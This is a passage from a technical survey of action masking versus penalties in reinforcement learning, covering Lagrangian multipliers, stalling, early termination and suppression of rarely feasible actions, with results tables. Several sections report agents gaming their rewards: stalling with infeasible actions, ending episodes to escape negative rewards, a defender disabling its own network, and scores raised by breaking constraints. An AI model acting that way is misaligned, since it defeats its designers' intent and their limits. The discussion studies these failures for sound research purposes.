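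Averaged over the whole cycle, the agent overspends 0.1 times per run, which is the allowed rate. But if training stops at the wrong moment, the finished agent overspends five times as often. The best policy within the allowance takes the first job in a randomly chosen fifth of runs and has an expected reward of 2.9. At λ = 4, this policy is no better than always taking the job or always saving, so the penalty alone does not lead the agent to it. Massiani and colleagues (2021) show that this problem can arise whenever the designer allows some risk. Even the best policy within the allowance overspends in one run out of ten, which breaks a hard constraint.

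Setting the allowance to zero avoids the cycle, because the update can then only raise λ. The update thus searches automatically for a sufficient penalty. However, every accidental violation during exploration also raises λ, even when the policy no longer needs correcting.

One attempt to dampen the oscillation, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* attributes to Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, borrows from industrial controllers and also considers the current size of the violation and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends this by estimating outside disturbances and correcting for them. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the averaging problem by learning a separate penalty weight for each state. The network that stores these weights can make the oscillation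 worse, partly because it may also set them too high in safe states near a hazard. The paper therefore adds a correction that responds immediately to violations.

Fard and Yuan point out that when several agents share a budget, adjusting multipliers may never lead to the best joint policy and may not converge at all. Their planner first sets the amount to spend each year, then uses an optimisation program to choose repairs within that amount.

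Ramanujam and colleagues tested five constrained algorithms on eight of the planning problems in SafeOR-Gym and compared them with the optimum found by a conventional solver. The table shows their results for TRPO-Lagrangian, one of the two algorithms that use multipliers and among the best overall. Higher rewards are better, and a violation cost of zero means full compliance:

| Problem | Solver's reward | Agent's reward | Agent's violation cost |
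|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid expansion | −268 | −352 | 0 |
| Inventory | 11,266 | 7,198 | 0 |
| Maintenance scheduling | −1,222 | −1,273 | 20 |
| Generator scheduling | −197,258 | −218,334 | 9 |
| Grid storage | −54,173 | −90,266 | 0.02 |
| Blending | 1,800 | 0.03 | 190 |
| Chemical production, simpler version | 364 | −12 | 71 |
| Chemical production, detailed version | 364 | −11 | 71 |

On the first four problems, at least one of the five algorithms came reasonably close to the optimum with few or no violations, but none did on the other four. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that blending and chemical production are difficult because the feasible actions form irregular sets and because whether a batch can start depends on earlier decisions about equipment and materials.

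Some agents scored better than the solver by violating constraints. In maintenance scheduling, one reached −1,188 with a violation cost of 752. In grid expansion, the other multiplier-based algorithm reached −19 with a cost of 689,140. The solver's plan is the best one that respects every constraint, so any higher score must come from violations, just as overspending earned more than saving when L was below 4. Ramanujam and colleagues conclude that enforcing hard constraints when the agent selects an action may be safer than relying on soft penalties. Their results show where constrained training struggles, but they did not measure how much a mask would help because they did not test masked agents on these problems.

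### A penalty in training and a mask in use

Designers can also use a penalty to teach the agent and a mask to enforce the limit afterwards. Jeong, Ko and Hong did this in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) for a simulated mobile network with three base stations and 20 users. Over 10,000 time slots, each station had enough energy to be active 60% of the time, and each user could switch stations in at most 1.5% of slots.

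The study compared two ways of setting the penalty weights for energy and switches. The first uses Lagrange multipliers, which stay fixed during a run and change between runs. The second comes from Lyapunov optimisation, a method for keeping queues stable, and changes the weights within a run. Each budget has a virtual queue whose length is the penalty weight. The queue starts at zero, grows when the agents use more than the allowance for a slot, and shrinks when they use less.

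Jeong and colleagues left the budget mask off during training so that the agents would learn from violations. After training, the mask turned off any station without enough energy for another slot and, once a user had no switches left, kept that user on their last station. Like the insulin mask, it guarantees that every run stays within budget.

When the researchers removed the mask and its guarantee, the trained agents broke an energy or switching budget in at least 96% of runs under every learning method. Keeping average use near the limit offers little protection when there are 23 budgets. If each budget had an independent 13% chance of being broken in a run, about 96% of runs would break at least one.

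The penalties were still useful, because a mask stops an agent from using too much energy but does not teach it to spread that use over time. A simple rule that always used the strongest signal had the same mask but exhausted its energy early, leaving no station active in 40% of slots. For two learning agents that differed mainly in how they set penalties, the figure was 7% with multipliers and 9% with queues. However, Jeong and colleagues did not train any agents with the mask on, so their results do not show whether such agents would have learned to pace their energy use equally well.

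Multipliers and queues also had different weaknesses. The multiplier agent trained for 70 runs and the queue agent for only ten. But a queue starts every run with an energy penalty of zero, and in runs of 2,000 slots, the agents could use up much of their energy before the penalty had risen enough to restrain them. The share of slots without an active station was 16% with queues and 5% with multipliers. Making the penalty eight times as sensitive to the queue reduced the queue agent's share to 8%, so the designer still has to choose a scale even when the penalty adjusts itself.

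### A certain fact in a noisy signal

Reboul and colleagues object that penalties mix information about feasibility with information about reward. Rewards are often random, so an agent has to try an action many times to estimate its average result. But if a server rejects a job because it has too few cores, one rejection is enough to show that the action is infeasible in that state. A penalty turns this certain fact into another number for the agent to average.

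Suppose the dispatcher values an infeasible action at 2 and its best feasible action at 1. It tries the infeasible one and receives −4. If each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest result, and we ignore later rewards, the estimate falls only to 1.4. The infeasible action still looks best, so the dispatcher tries it again, and the estimate drops to 0.86, below the feasible action's 1. An agent that recorded the first refusal would not have made the second attempt.

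Defenders of penalties can partly answer this objection by estimating rewards and violation costs separately. With a Lagrange multiplier, the program can estimate an action's effect on expected reward and on expected cost, and combine the two only when it updates the policy, so random job payments do not add noise to the cost estimate. The agent still treats a refusal as one sample among many, though. To treat it as proof that an action is infeasible, the agent has to remember which actions the environment has ruled out, which means learning a mask.

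The objection is weaker when a violation depends on chance. In the two-job example, the agent is allowed to take the first job, and doing so leads to overspending only if the second job arrives and the agent accepts it too. The agent has to weigh a certain gain of 2 against a 50% risk, so it needs an average over many runs rather than the result of one.

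## The case for leaving the action space unrestricted

With an unrestricted action space, the designer doesn't need a correct feasibility test for every action, as masking requires, or a suitable penalty size. The reward describes only what the designer wants, such as finished jobs, and the agent learns from experience which actions help achieve it. If infeasible actions achieve nothing, a good policy will avoid most of them anyway.

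Leaving out the penalty also avoids the harm a badly sized one can do. On the smallest map of Huang and Ontañón's strategy game, agents that lost 1 point for every infeasible action finished training with a score of 0, while agents with no penalty scored about 30. Agents with a penalty of 0.01 scored 40, but the designer has to find that value first.

*A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (Kunz, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar collapse in a simulated network of ten computers. The agent played an attacker that scored points by exploiting weaknesses and using stolen credentials to take over machines. The original simulator crashed whenever an agent tried an infeasible action, so the researchers added a program that replaced each one with a random feasible action. With a penalty of 1 per infeasible choice, the agent scored 0. It never used "connect", the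 action that takes over another machine, because many combinations of machine, port and credentials are infeasible. Without the penalty, it scored 283.

A third version, which scored 359, gave the agent a reward of 0 for an infeasible choice instead of the reward earned by the random replacement, so the agent no longer got credit for actions it had not chosen. An agent trained this way later scored 321 ± 34, so the gap between 283 and 359 may be partly chance. The replacements also kept the attack moving after an infeasible choice, which simply rejecting the choice would not do.

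### What a refusal costs

Even without a penalty, a rejected action uses up a step. In a state with value V, this lowers the agent's expected return by (1 − γ)V, or 0.1 if V = 10 and γ = 0.99.

Unlike a fixed penalty, this implicit penalty grows with the rewards, so the designer does not have to adjust it. If every job's reward is ten times as large, so are V and the loss from a wasted step.

The drawback is that wasting a step on an infeasible action barely lowers the discounted return when rewards are far away. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away is worth 0.37 now, and wasting a step reduces that by less than 0.004. Before the agent has found any reward, its estimate of V is near zero, so it has almost no reason to prefer feasible actions.

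On the larger maps in Huang and Ontañón's game, agents trained without a penalty scored 1 point or less, and in 187 to 199 of the 200 steps they gave orders to an empty square or to a unit they did not control. A penalty of 0.01 almost eliminated these mistakes, but the agents still scored no more than 1. They had learned which units they could command, but not how to harvest resources.

*Delay Constrained Buffer-Aided Relay Selection in the Internet of Things* (2020) considers a wireless network where the agent earns a reward only when a data packet arrives on time. The paper explains that if infeasible actions and unsuccessful feasible ones all earn zero, the agent takes a long time to tell them apart, but that if infeasible actions incur a penalty, the agent may settle for any action that avoids it.

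In the cluster schedulers where an infeasible action has the same effect as waiting, trying to send a job from an empty slot does no harm when waiting is the best decision. *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (2025) warns about this equivalence in a power grid, where an agent may try to disconnect a line that is already disconnected. If the environment does nothing in response, the agent cannot distinguish a mistaken order from a deliberate decision to wait. The paper masks such orders.

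### When stalling pays

When rewards are negative, the implicit penalty for infeasible actions becomes an incentive. Suppose the dispatcher loses a point for every unfinished job each time the clock advances, and its best feasible plan is worth −10. If the environment rejects an infeasible action without advancing the clock, then with a discount factor of 0.99, trying one before following the plan is worth 0.99 × −10 = −9.9, which is better than following it immediately. After 100 rejected attempts, the plan's discounted value is −3.7, and if the dispatcher stalls forever, its return is zero.

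Here, even a pointless action such as sending a job from an empty slot is better than every feasible action, contrary to what Zabounidis and colleagues assume.

To stop the stalling, the designer needs a penalty p that makes a refusal worse than acting:

−p + γV < V, so p > (1 − γ)|V|.

For V = −10, p must exceed 0.1, because at p = 0.1 stalling forever gives a return of −0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = −10, the same as the best plan. The penalty has to be large enough for the state with the lowest value, so if some state has a value of −1,000, p must exceed 10. An ordinary penalty for each step has the same effect, provided that the agent also receives it after a refused action.

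In the dungeon game NetHack, walking into a wall or browsing a menu does not advance the game clock. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) deducts 0.001 for each such action. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, repeating these actions forever is worth −0.1, so the penalty would deter stalling only in states where continuing is worth more than that. But the game's tasks mostly offer positive rewards, such as 100 points for reaching a staircase, so an agent already has a reason to keep going. *Syllabus* (2024) uses a NetHack environment that ends the episode if the clock has not advanced for 150 steps. In a task with only negative rewards, this rule would encourage stalling, because the agent could avoid all later penalties by walking into a wall 150 times.

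These safeguards show that designers expect stalling, but not how often agents learn to avoid costs this way. The agents in Huang and Ontañón's game had no costs to avoid, so they wasted their steps for a different reason. *PokeRL* (2026), which trains an agent to play Pokémon Red, adds penalties to discourage endless loops, such as alternating between two buttons. Many of the actions in these loops are feasible, so the loops are not clear examples either.

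A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban provides more direct evidence that agents exploit a low-penalty way to pass time. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) gave the network a "do nothing" action with a smaller penalty than moving, and the network replaced many of its circling moves with this action. Waiting was feasible here and seems to have been useful. When the researchers made the network pause for six steps to compute, about 75% of the early circling disappeared.

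### When ending the episode pays

If an infeasible action ends the episode, the agent loses all of the state's value V, which is a hundred times what it loses from a refusal when γ = 0.99. But if V is −10, ending the episode gains the agent 10, so the penalty must be greater than 10 to remove the incentive.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that an idealised agent with perfect knowledge of its environment will avoid actions that are certain to end its existence if rewards are never negative, and seek them if rewards are always negative, because the value after the end is implicitly zero. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows the effect in a balancing task, where combining costs with early endings created a false optimum in which the controller ended the episode as soon as possible.

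In the cyberattack simulation, Kunz and colleagues also trained a defender, which loses a point for every point the attacker gains. The defender must keep at least 60% of the network available. If it fails, the episode ends and it loses another 5,000 points. Without this penalty, a defender acting at random would have scored better than a trained one by disabling its own network. Against a trained attacker, the random defender broke the availability rule after about 140 steps, by which time the attacker had scored 73 points, while the trained defender lost 138 points over a full episode of 2,000 steps.

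One remedy is to add a constant to every reward until none is negative, so that staying in the episode is never worse than leaving it. In tasks that are supposed to end, this can discourage the agent from finishing. Suppose a delivery takes five steps, each with a reward of −1. Adding 2 to each reward raises the total from −5 to 5, but an agent that never delivers the parcel can collect 1 point per step indefinitely. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) warns that an agent with only positive rewards may avoid a successful ending for this reason.

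The alternative is to give a low reward only when a violation ends the episode. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* that if this final reward is low enough, the best policy is the same as in the original constrained problem. The designer therefore still has to choose the size of a penalty.

Ending the episode can still speed up learning, because the agent spends no time in states it should never enter. For one class of deterministic problems, Sun and colleagues derive a bound on the reward lost during learning, which depends on how many states are forbidden. If 900 of 1,000 states are forbidden, ending episodes early can make the worst-case loss about ten times smaller. But the agent may see too little of the permitted states to learn the task. In Kunz and colleagues' simulation, an attacker trained alongside a defender that kept ending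 episodes scored 6 against an undefended network. When violations no longer ended training episodes, the score rose to 310.

Ending episodes early can stop learning altogether when there are many constraints. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) trained a four-legged robot in simulation with more than 60 constraint terms. When any violation cut off all future rewards, the trained robot earned no reward. When the probability of a cut-off depended on how serious the violation was, the robot earned a reward of 683 and exceeded its torque limits only 0.5% of the time. This graded cut-off gives the robot a signal for recovering from a violation, but it also allows small violations when the benefit is large enough.

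The method requires rewards that are never negative, or that have a lower limit a constant can offset. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) explains how a common reward design breaks this condition. Suppose a robot receives 1 for its task and loses 3 for energy use, a total of −2. A violation that halves this reward raises the total to −1, and one that removes the reward entirely raises it to 0. If the violation also helps with the task, the robot is "rewarded twice over". The paper therefore gives the robot a positive reward for low energy use instead of a penalty for high use.

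### When the environment carries out the action

An infeasible action that the environment carries out can do good as well as harm. If the reward reflects both correctly, an unrestricted agent learns the true trade-off, including cases where following a rule does more harm than it prevents. A mask would stop the agent from discovering those cases, and a penalty on top of the real harm would make breaking the rule seem worse than it is.

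Suppose the patient job would finish after 10 steps on server C, where the rule forbids it, or after 15 on B. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, using C raises the discounted reward by 0.044. If one breach in 1,000 leads to a leak that lowers the reward by 20, the expected penalty is 0.02, so the agent learns to break the rule. It would follow the rule only if the penalty for a leak were more than about 44. A hospital that always wants to keep its records off C cannot rely on this reward.

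The agent also has to cause the harm to learn about it, because, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, reinforcement-learning algorithms learn about bad states only by visiting them. This matters little in an Atari game, where the agent can start again after losing, but the hospital dispatcher would need 1,000 breaches on average to observe a single leak.

An agent loses much less reward while learning from mistakes when every attempt reveals whether it was feasible. Reboul and colleagues study a model in which feasibility depends linearly on d known features and every attempt reveals the exact score that determines feasibility. An agent that never repeats a known mistake makes at most d mistakes in this model. With 20 features and episodes of 100 steps worth up to 1 point each, the total loss is at most 2,000 points. This guarantee requires the agent to keep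 track of what each attempt revealed, which an ordinary unrestricted agent does not do.

No fixed penalty for harm makes a constraint hard if rewards are unbounded, as Balogh's thresholds showed. For this reason, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) keeps violations out of the reward. Its agent estimates violations and rewards separately, keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward. In *Planning or Learning* (2026), a maintenance study, masks reduced breakdowns more than larger failure penalties did, but at a higher total cost.

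### Shorter and fuller action lists

Designers can also remove an action from every state. Unlike an exact mask, this can remove feasible actions. Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020), in *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called such changes action-space shaping and found them common in video game competitions. In Minecraft, for example, competitors often removed "sneak" and "backward". An agent that picks at random between moving forward and backward tends to jitter on the spot instead of exploring.

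Their experiments gave some support to both short and full lists of actions. In a simple navigation task, agents learned more slowly as the researchers added buttons that did nothing. Allowing the agent to move backward also slowed learning in Obstacle Tower, a 3D platform game. But in the harder Doom tasks, agents with more movement buttons performed better. Across six Atari games, the average results did not clearly differ, although in the racing game Enduro, agents with the full set of 18 buttons did better than those with only the nine the game needs. Kanervisto and colleagues advised designers to start with only the necessary actions and, once the agent can learn, add others back to see whether they improve the result.

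They also tested masks in four small StarCraft II tasks, where choosing an unavailable action has no effect. Masking made no difference when agents collected scattered minerals or fought a small army. It improved results considerably when agents had to build an economy, and it was crucial when they had to build facilities and train soldiers. The last two tasks may depend more on actions that are available only after earlier steps. Zabounidis and colleagues show that unmasked training can suppress rarely feasible actions before the agent first needs them.

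## Why agents without a mask can learn slowly

An agent without a mask spends part of its training on actions that cannot work. It can also learn to avoid an action everywhere because it failed in every place the agent has seen so far, and then rarely try it in the one place where it would succeed. How much this slows learning varies widely. In one strategy game, agents without a mask learned almost nothing in the time that masked agents needed to master the task, while in a railway simulation the two ended up performing equally well.

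### Finding the worker

In 2020, Huang and Ontañón used μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game, to measure how wasted attempts affect learning. The agent commands a base and a worker. It earns 1 point when the worker harvests a resource and another when the worker returns it to the base. A game lasts at most 200 steps. They trained PPO for 500,000 steps on each of four square maps, with four random seeds per treatment.

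The task hardly changes from map to map, because the worker always starts near the resources. But every order has to name the square of the unit that should carry it out, and larger maps have more squares. Usually only the base and the worker can obey, so a random pick finds a usable unit 2 times in 16 on the smallest map and 2 times in 576 on the largest. The table gives the average score at the end of training:

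| Map | Chance of a usable unit | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.01 | No penalty | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 0 | 30 | 40 | 30.25 | 40 |
| 10 × 10 | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 40 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.3% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 |

A score of 40 means 20 deliveries. Masked agents reached this score on every map, after 9% of training on the smallest and 18% on the largest. Agents without a mask reached it only on the smallest map with a penalty of 0.01, after 14% of training. The averages of about 30 probably come from three successful runs and one failure.

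Much of the difference comes from how rarely a random order succeeds without the mask. Suppose the worker is standing next to a resource. To harvest it, the agent must pick the worker's square, then "harvest" from six types of order, then the right one of four directions. On the largest map, which has 576 squares, a random order does this once in 576 × 6 × 4 = 13,824 tries, so 500,000 steps would produce about 36 harvests. The mask leaves only two units to choose from, so a random order succeeds once in 48 tries and the same training would produce more than 10,000 harvests.

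Agents without a mask found their first reward within the first 3.5% of training in every case, and masked agents within the first 0.1%. The agents without a mask still had most of their training left, but they probably found rewards too rarely afterwards for PPO to reinforce the behaviour that earned them.

Penalties made the imbalance worse. On the largest map, an agent giving random orders would pick an unusable unit nearly 13,800 times for each harvest. With a penalty of 1, it would lose nearly 13,800 points for each one it earned, and even with a penalty of 0.01 it would lose 138. The quickest way to stop losing points is to select a usable unit and have it do nothing useful. Most penalised agents on the larger maps learned to do roughly this.

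The mask covered only some of the choices, but those it left open, such as the direction, have the same few options on every map. This helps explain why masked training slowed down so little as the maps grew. The other agents learned slowly, but the experiment covers one task and a short training run, so it doesn't show that they would never have learned.

Huang and Ontañón's naive variant, which samples with the mask but updates without it, helps separate the effect of restricting what the agent tries from the effect of updating correctly. Like properly masked agents, naive agents tried only usable units, and they scored 60, 40, 40 and 38.5 from the smallest map to the largest. On the smallest, they learned to cross the map and harvest a second set of resources. Restricting what the agent tries was therefore enough to make the task learnable. The correct update mattered more for speed. On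 the largest map, naive agents needed 49% of training to reach 40, while properly masked agents needed 18%.

### The least that discovery can cost

PPO is an inefficient way to learn which actions are feasible, since it may repeat the same mistake thousands of times. But Reboul and colleagues prove that in some environments, every learner has to lose reward to find this out. Their example is a room with many doors, only one of which opens. Trying any other door ends the episode, and the agent loses all the reward it could have collected.

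If an episode has H steps worth up to 1 point each and feasibility depends on d unknown quantities, the expected loss in the worst case is at least H(d − 1)/4, given enough episodes. With 100 steps and 20 unknowns, that is 475 points. An agent that never repeats a known mistake loses at most 2,000 points in the same setting, but its expected loss in the worst case is still at least 475.

How many points the agent loses by experimenting also depends on when it experiments. In a variation of the example, some doors lead to a long detour, and the agent can test the same unknowns at the end of it. A failed test in the first room loses all 100 points, while one at the end of the detour leaves the agent with 98. Reboul and colleagues show that an optimistic learner never uses the detour, because it assumes that each untried door in the first room might be the right one. Their alternative learner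 plans where to experiment, so it can take the detour and lose fewer points. Ordinary PPO tries actions in proportion to their current probabilities wherever it is, without planning where to experiment.

### Unlearning an action before its first use

Suppose a game character has to walk along a corridor to reach a staircase. In the corridor, "descend" does nothing, so training makes the agent less likely to choose it there. The network uses many of the same parameters for the corridor and the staircase, so the agent also becomes less likely to choose "descend" on the staircase, before the character ever reaches it. Zabounidis and colleagues call this *valid action suppression*.

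The analysis covers a policy whose logits are linear in a fixed set of features. For each state s, the network produces a list of numbers φ(s), and each action a has a list of weights w_a. The action's logit is the dot product of the two lists, which multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. In a deep network, φ(s) corresponds to the output of the last layer before the logits.

Let s* be an unvisited state where action a is feasible. The theorem has two conditions. The first is that in every state visited so far, a is infeasible and worse than the best feasible action by some margin. The second is that the feature vector φ(s*) overlaps with those of the visited states, meaning that it has a positive dot product with their weighted average. The average gives more weight to states where the agent tries a often and does badly with it.

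Under these conditions, each update lowers the logit of a at s* by

κ = η φ(s*) · E[π(a|s) |A(s, a)| φ(s)],

where η is the learning rate, E is the average over visited states, π(a|s) is the action's current probability, and A(s, a) is its *advantage*, the difference between its value and the average value of the actions the policy would choose. If K is the sum of these reductions and n is the number of actions, then

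π(a|s*) ≤ e^(−K)/n.

The proof uses the fact that the changes to the logits in each state add up to zero. If all n logits start at zero, each contributes e^0 = 1 to the denominator of the softmax, so the denominator starts at n. Changes that add up to zero cannot reduce it, because e^x rises more when x increases from zero than it falls when x decreases by the same amount. The numerator for a has fallen to e^(−K), so the probability of a is at most e^(−K)/n.

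For example, suppose every corridor state has the features (1, 0) and the staircase has (0.8, 0.6). If training lowers the logit of "descend" by 6.9 in the corridor, it also lowers it by 0.8 × 6.9 ≈ 5.5 on the staircase. With 43 actions, the probability of choosing "descend" there drops from 1/43 to at most e^(−5.5)/43, or about 1 in 10,000. If the two sets of features had nothing in common, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), the logit on the staircase would not change.

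A mask prevents this suppression because it leaves the logit of "descend" out of every update in the corridor. It does not protect an action that is feasible in the corridor but has no use until later. Training in the corridor suppresses that action too, by the same mathematics.

The first condition is slightly too weak for the proof. A policy-gradient update lowers an action's logit if the action is worse than the policy's average, but an action can be worse than the best feasible one and still be better than average. Suppose a policy is equally likely to choose two feasible actions worth 4 and 0 and an infeasible one worth 3. The average is 2.33, so training at first makes the infeasible action more likely. This can happen in dangerous games, where doing nothing beats most random moves. As the policy improves, its average approaches the value of the best action, and the gap between them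 matters less.

The bound is exponential in K, but K need not grow steadily with training. Each reduction is proportional to the action's current probability in the visited states, so the reductions shrink as the updates lower that probability. With plain policy gradients and a constant advantage, each halving of the probability takes about twice as many updates as the one before. The conference version by Zabounidis and colleagues describes the probability as decaying exponentially in the number of gradient steps, which would require reductions of roughly constant size. PPO rescales advantages and its optimiser rescales small gradients, so the actual rate has to be measured in experiments.

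### What an entropy bonus can do

An entropy bonus keeps a policy exploring, so it seems a natural remedy. Zabounidis and colleagues derive a floor for the suppressed probability of

exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ))),

where r_max is the largest possible reward per step and β is the weight of the bonus. The idea is that as the action becomes rarer, the bonus for choosing it grows without limit, while the possible loss from choosing it does not.

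At ordinary settings, this floor is too low to offer any protection. Two of the three networks in their main experiments used β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. Even if the largest reward were only 1, the floor would be e^(−10,000), which is effectively zero. To guarantee a probability of at least 1%, β would have to be about 22, and a bonus of that size would overwhelm the rewards.

A more basic problem is that an agent receives the entropy bonus only in states it visits. The conference version calls entropy regularisation "reactive rather than preventive". It does not directly update the policy on a staircase the agent has never reached, and it starts to counteract suppression only after the agent has arrived, when the probability of "descend" is already small. A stronger bonus can still help indirectly by keeping "descend" more likely in the corridor, but the agent then wastes more steps there.

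### Suppression and recovery in Craftax and MiniHack

Zabounidis and colleagues tested the prediction in Craftax, a survival game with nine floors. Usually, only five to eight of its 43 actions are feasible. For example, "descend" is feasible only when the character is standing on a ladder and has killed at least eight monsters on that floor. An infeasible action has no effect and earns no reward, so the unmasked agents had an unrestricted action space.

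Without a mask, the probability of "descend" in states where it was feasible fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. For masked agents, the same probability stayed between about 0.5 and 1. Early in training, agents without a mask chose a feasible action in fewer than 15% of steps, about the same as random choice.

The agents recovered once they had stood on ladders often enough to learn what "descend" does there. At a probability of 0.0001, an agent tries the action about once in every 10,000 steps it spends on a ladder. An agent trained for 500,000 steps, as in μRTS, might never recover, but these agents trained for a billion frames, with 1,024 copies of the game running in parallel.

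The curves fit the theory but do not test it exactly, because the theorem is about states the agent has not yet reached, while the curves show states it had reached and where it could have descended. Zabounidis and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.4 to 0.8 between the network's features for states where an action was feasible and its features for states where it was not, which supports the assumption that these features overlap.

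They trained three kinds of network: one without memory, a recurrent one, and a hybrid that combines a transformer with another type of sequence model. The table shows the average final returns over four seeds. Craftax-Classic is a smaller version with 17 actions and one floor:

| Network | Craftax, no mask | Craftax, masked | Classic, no mask | Classic, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 26.9 | 30.4 | 19.2 | 19.3 |
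| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| Hybrid | 43.9 | 45.6 | 19.2 | 18.9 |

In full Craftax, masking raised the final return by 13% for the simplest network and 4% for the other two. In Classic, it made almost no difference. The masked agents were scored with the mask still in place, and their performance collapsed without it. The delay of 100 million frames was only a tenth of the training run, so the unmasked agents had plenty of time to catch up.

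MiniHack Corridor-5 is a set of rooms with doors between them. The agent has 11 actions and must open doors to reach the exit. By default, the environment deducts 0.01 for an infeasible action that uses no game time, so agents without a mask may have faced a small penalty. The probability of choosing "open door" next to a closed door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. All the agents eventually scored 0.9 or 1.0 out of 1, so final scores alone don't show the difference in learning speed. The hybrid network reached 1.0 after 84% of training without a mask and 63% with one, while the recurrent network reached it after 29% and 16%, respectively.

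### When one mistake spoils the whole solution

In puzzles and schedules, an agent may have to make a series of feasible choices before it receives any reward. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a small version of Sudoku where no number may appear twice in a row or column. They compared their own agent, which learns a mask, with ordinary PPO, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and a value-based method called Rainbow. The designer gives the masking agent the rules, and it learns to read the board from feedback on which moves broke those rules.

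The table shows the final rewards. The second column gives the chance of obeying the rules if the board starts empty and the agent fills each cell at random:

| Board | Chance at random | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Rainbow | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 1 in 8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 × 3 | 1 in 1,640 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 4 × 4 | 1 in 7.5 million | −2.6 | −3.4 | −2.6 | 2.1 |
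| 5 × 5 | 1 in 1.8 trillion | −5.2 | −5.3 | −4.5 | 2.7 |

All four methods solved the smallest board. On the largest, both PPO agents broke a rule in every training episode, while the agent with the learned mask did so in 4.3% of them. The number of actions grows only from 8 to 125 between these boards, so the number of moves in a row probably matters more than the number of actions to choose from. The same researchers also tested agents on placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Even with four queens on a 4 × 4 board, PPO scored 0, while the agent with the learned mask scored 1. Only 48 of the 43,680 ways to place the four queens one after another follow the rules throughout.

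Han and colleagues also trained two agents on a single action that broke a rule. PPO-Lagrangian made only that action less likely, while the agent with the learned mask ruled out four actions, because it could infer from the rules which others would fail for the same reason. Part of its advantage therefore comes from having the rules, which the other agents had to learn case by case.

A factory scheduler has a similar problem. In *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly*, Ali, Tirel and Hashim (2025) trained PPO to assign several tasks to workstations with each action. In their example factory with three workstations and five tasks, 336 combinations respect the workstations' capacities, and deadlines, supplies and the required order of tasks rule out more at each step. The agent is rewarded only when all the tasks are finished.

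Ali and colleagues found that PPO with a mask reached the optimal schedule within 400 episodes, but PPO with a negative reward for infeasible actions did not converge to the optimum. They tested only one penalised agent, so a different penalty might have done better. On the smallest μRTS map, reducing the penalty from 1 to 0.01 let the agent succeed where it had failed.

### A railway where masking hardly mattered

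Flatland is a simplified railway simulation built to test methods for rescheduling trains. Each train has five actions: go forward, turn left, turn right, stop, and "no-op", which continues whatever the train was doing. Stopping and no-op are always feasible, and a train never has more than two routes to choose from.

Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues (2020), in *Flatland-RL*, trained agents with three seeds on maps with five trains. On new maps, 81.3% of trains reached their destination under ordinary PPO and 80.5% under masked PPO. The results varied by several percentage points between seeds, so this difference means little. The paper also reports similar learning speeds. However, the project's documentation, AIcrowd's *Frame skipping and action masking*, reports that masking improved PPO's learning, though not its final performance relative to the other methods.

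The way Flatland handles infeasible actions probably explains why the mask added so little there. If a moving train tries to turn left where there is no switch, Flatland replaces the order with no-op and the train keeps going, which is what it should do on most stretches of track anyway. In μRTS, by contrast, an order sent to an empty square does nothing, and the worker stands idle.

The choice of learning method had a clearer effect than the mask. AIcrowd found that Ape-X, a value-based method that learns from a large store of past experience, learned fastest of all, without any mask. Stored experience lets an agent train repeatedly on a rare success, whereas PPO discards each batch after a few passes. In the Sudoku experiment, Rainbow, which also reuses old experience, did better than PPO on the 3 × 3 board but failed on the larger ones. AIcrowd did not test Ape-X with a mask, which might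 have made it faster still. The suppression theorem does not answer that question, because it applies to softmax policies trained with policy gradients.

### When the gap is large and when it closes

How slowly an agent learns without a mask depends on the share of actions that are feasible and on how the environment responds to infeasible ones. Suppose half of all actions are feasible and a task takes ten feasible steps. If the environment rejects infeasible actions and leaves the state unchanged, an agent choosing at random needs about 20 steps instead of ten. If one infeasible action ends the episode or spoils the solution, the agent completes all ten steps on average only once in 1,024 attempts. If 95% of actions were feasible, it would succeed in about 60% of attempts, and a mask would help much less.

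A mask therefore saves the most training time when feasible actions are rare, when rewards come only after many feasible actions in a row, or when a crucial action is infeasible in nearly every state the agent visits early in training. In Kanervisto and colleagues' StarCraft II experiments, masks helped only in the tasks that involved building, which fits this pattern.

Agents without a mask catch up when mistakes do little harm and they can train long enough to recover from them. In a fast simulator, a delay of 100 million frames may be acceptable, especially if computing the mask would slow down every step. On real equipment, or with a simulator that takes minutes per run, an agent may never get the number of attempts that let the Craftax agents catch up.

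## Whether a masked agent learns what makes an action feasible

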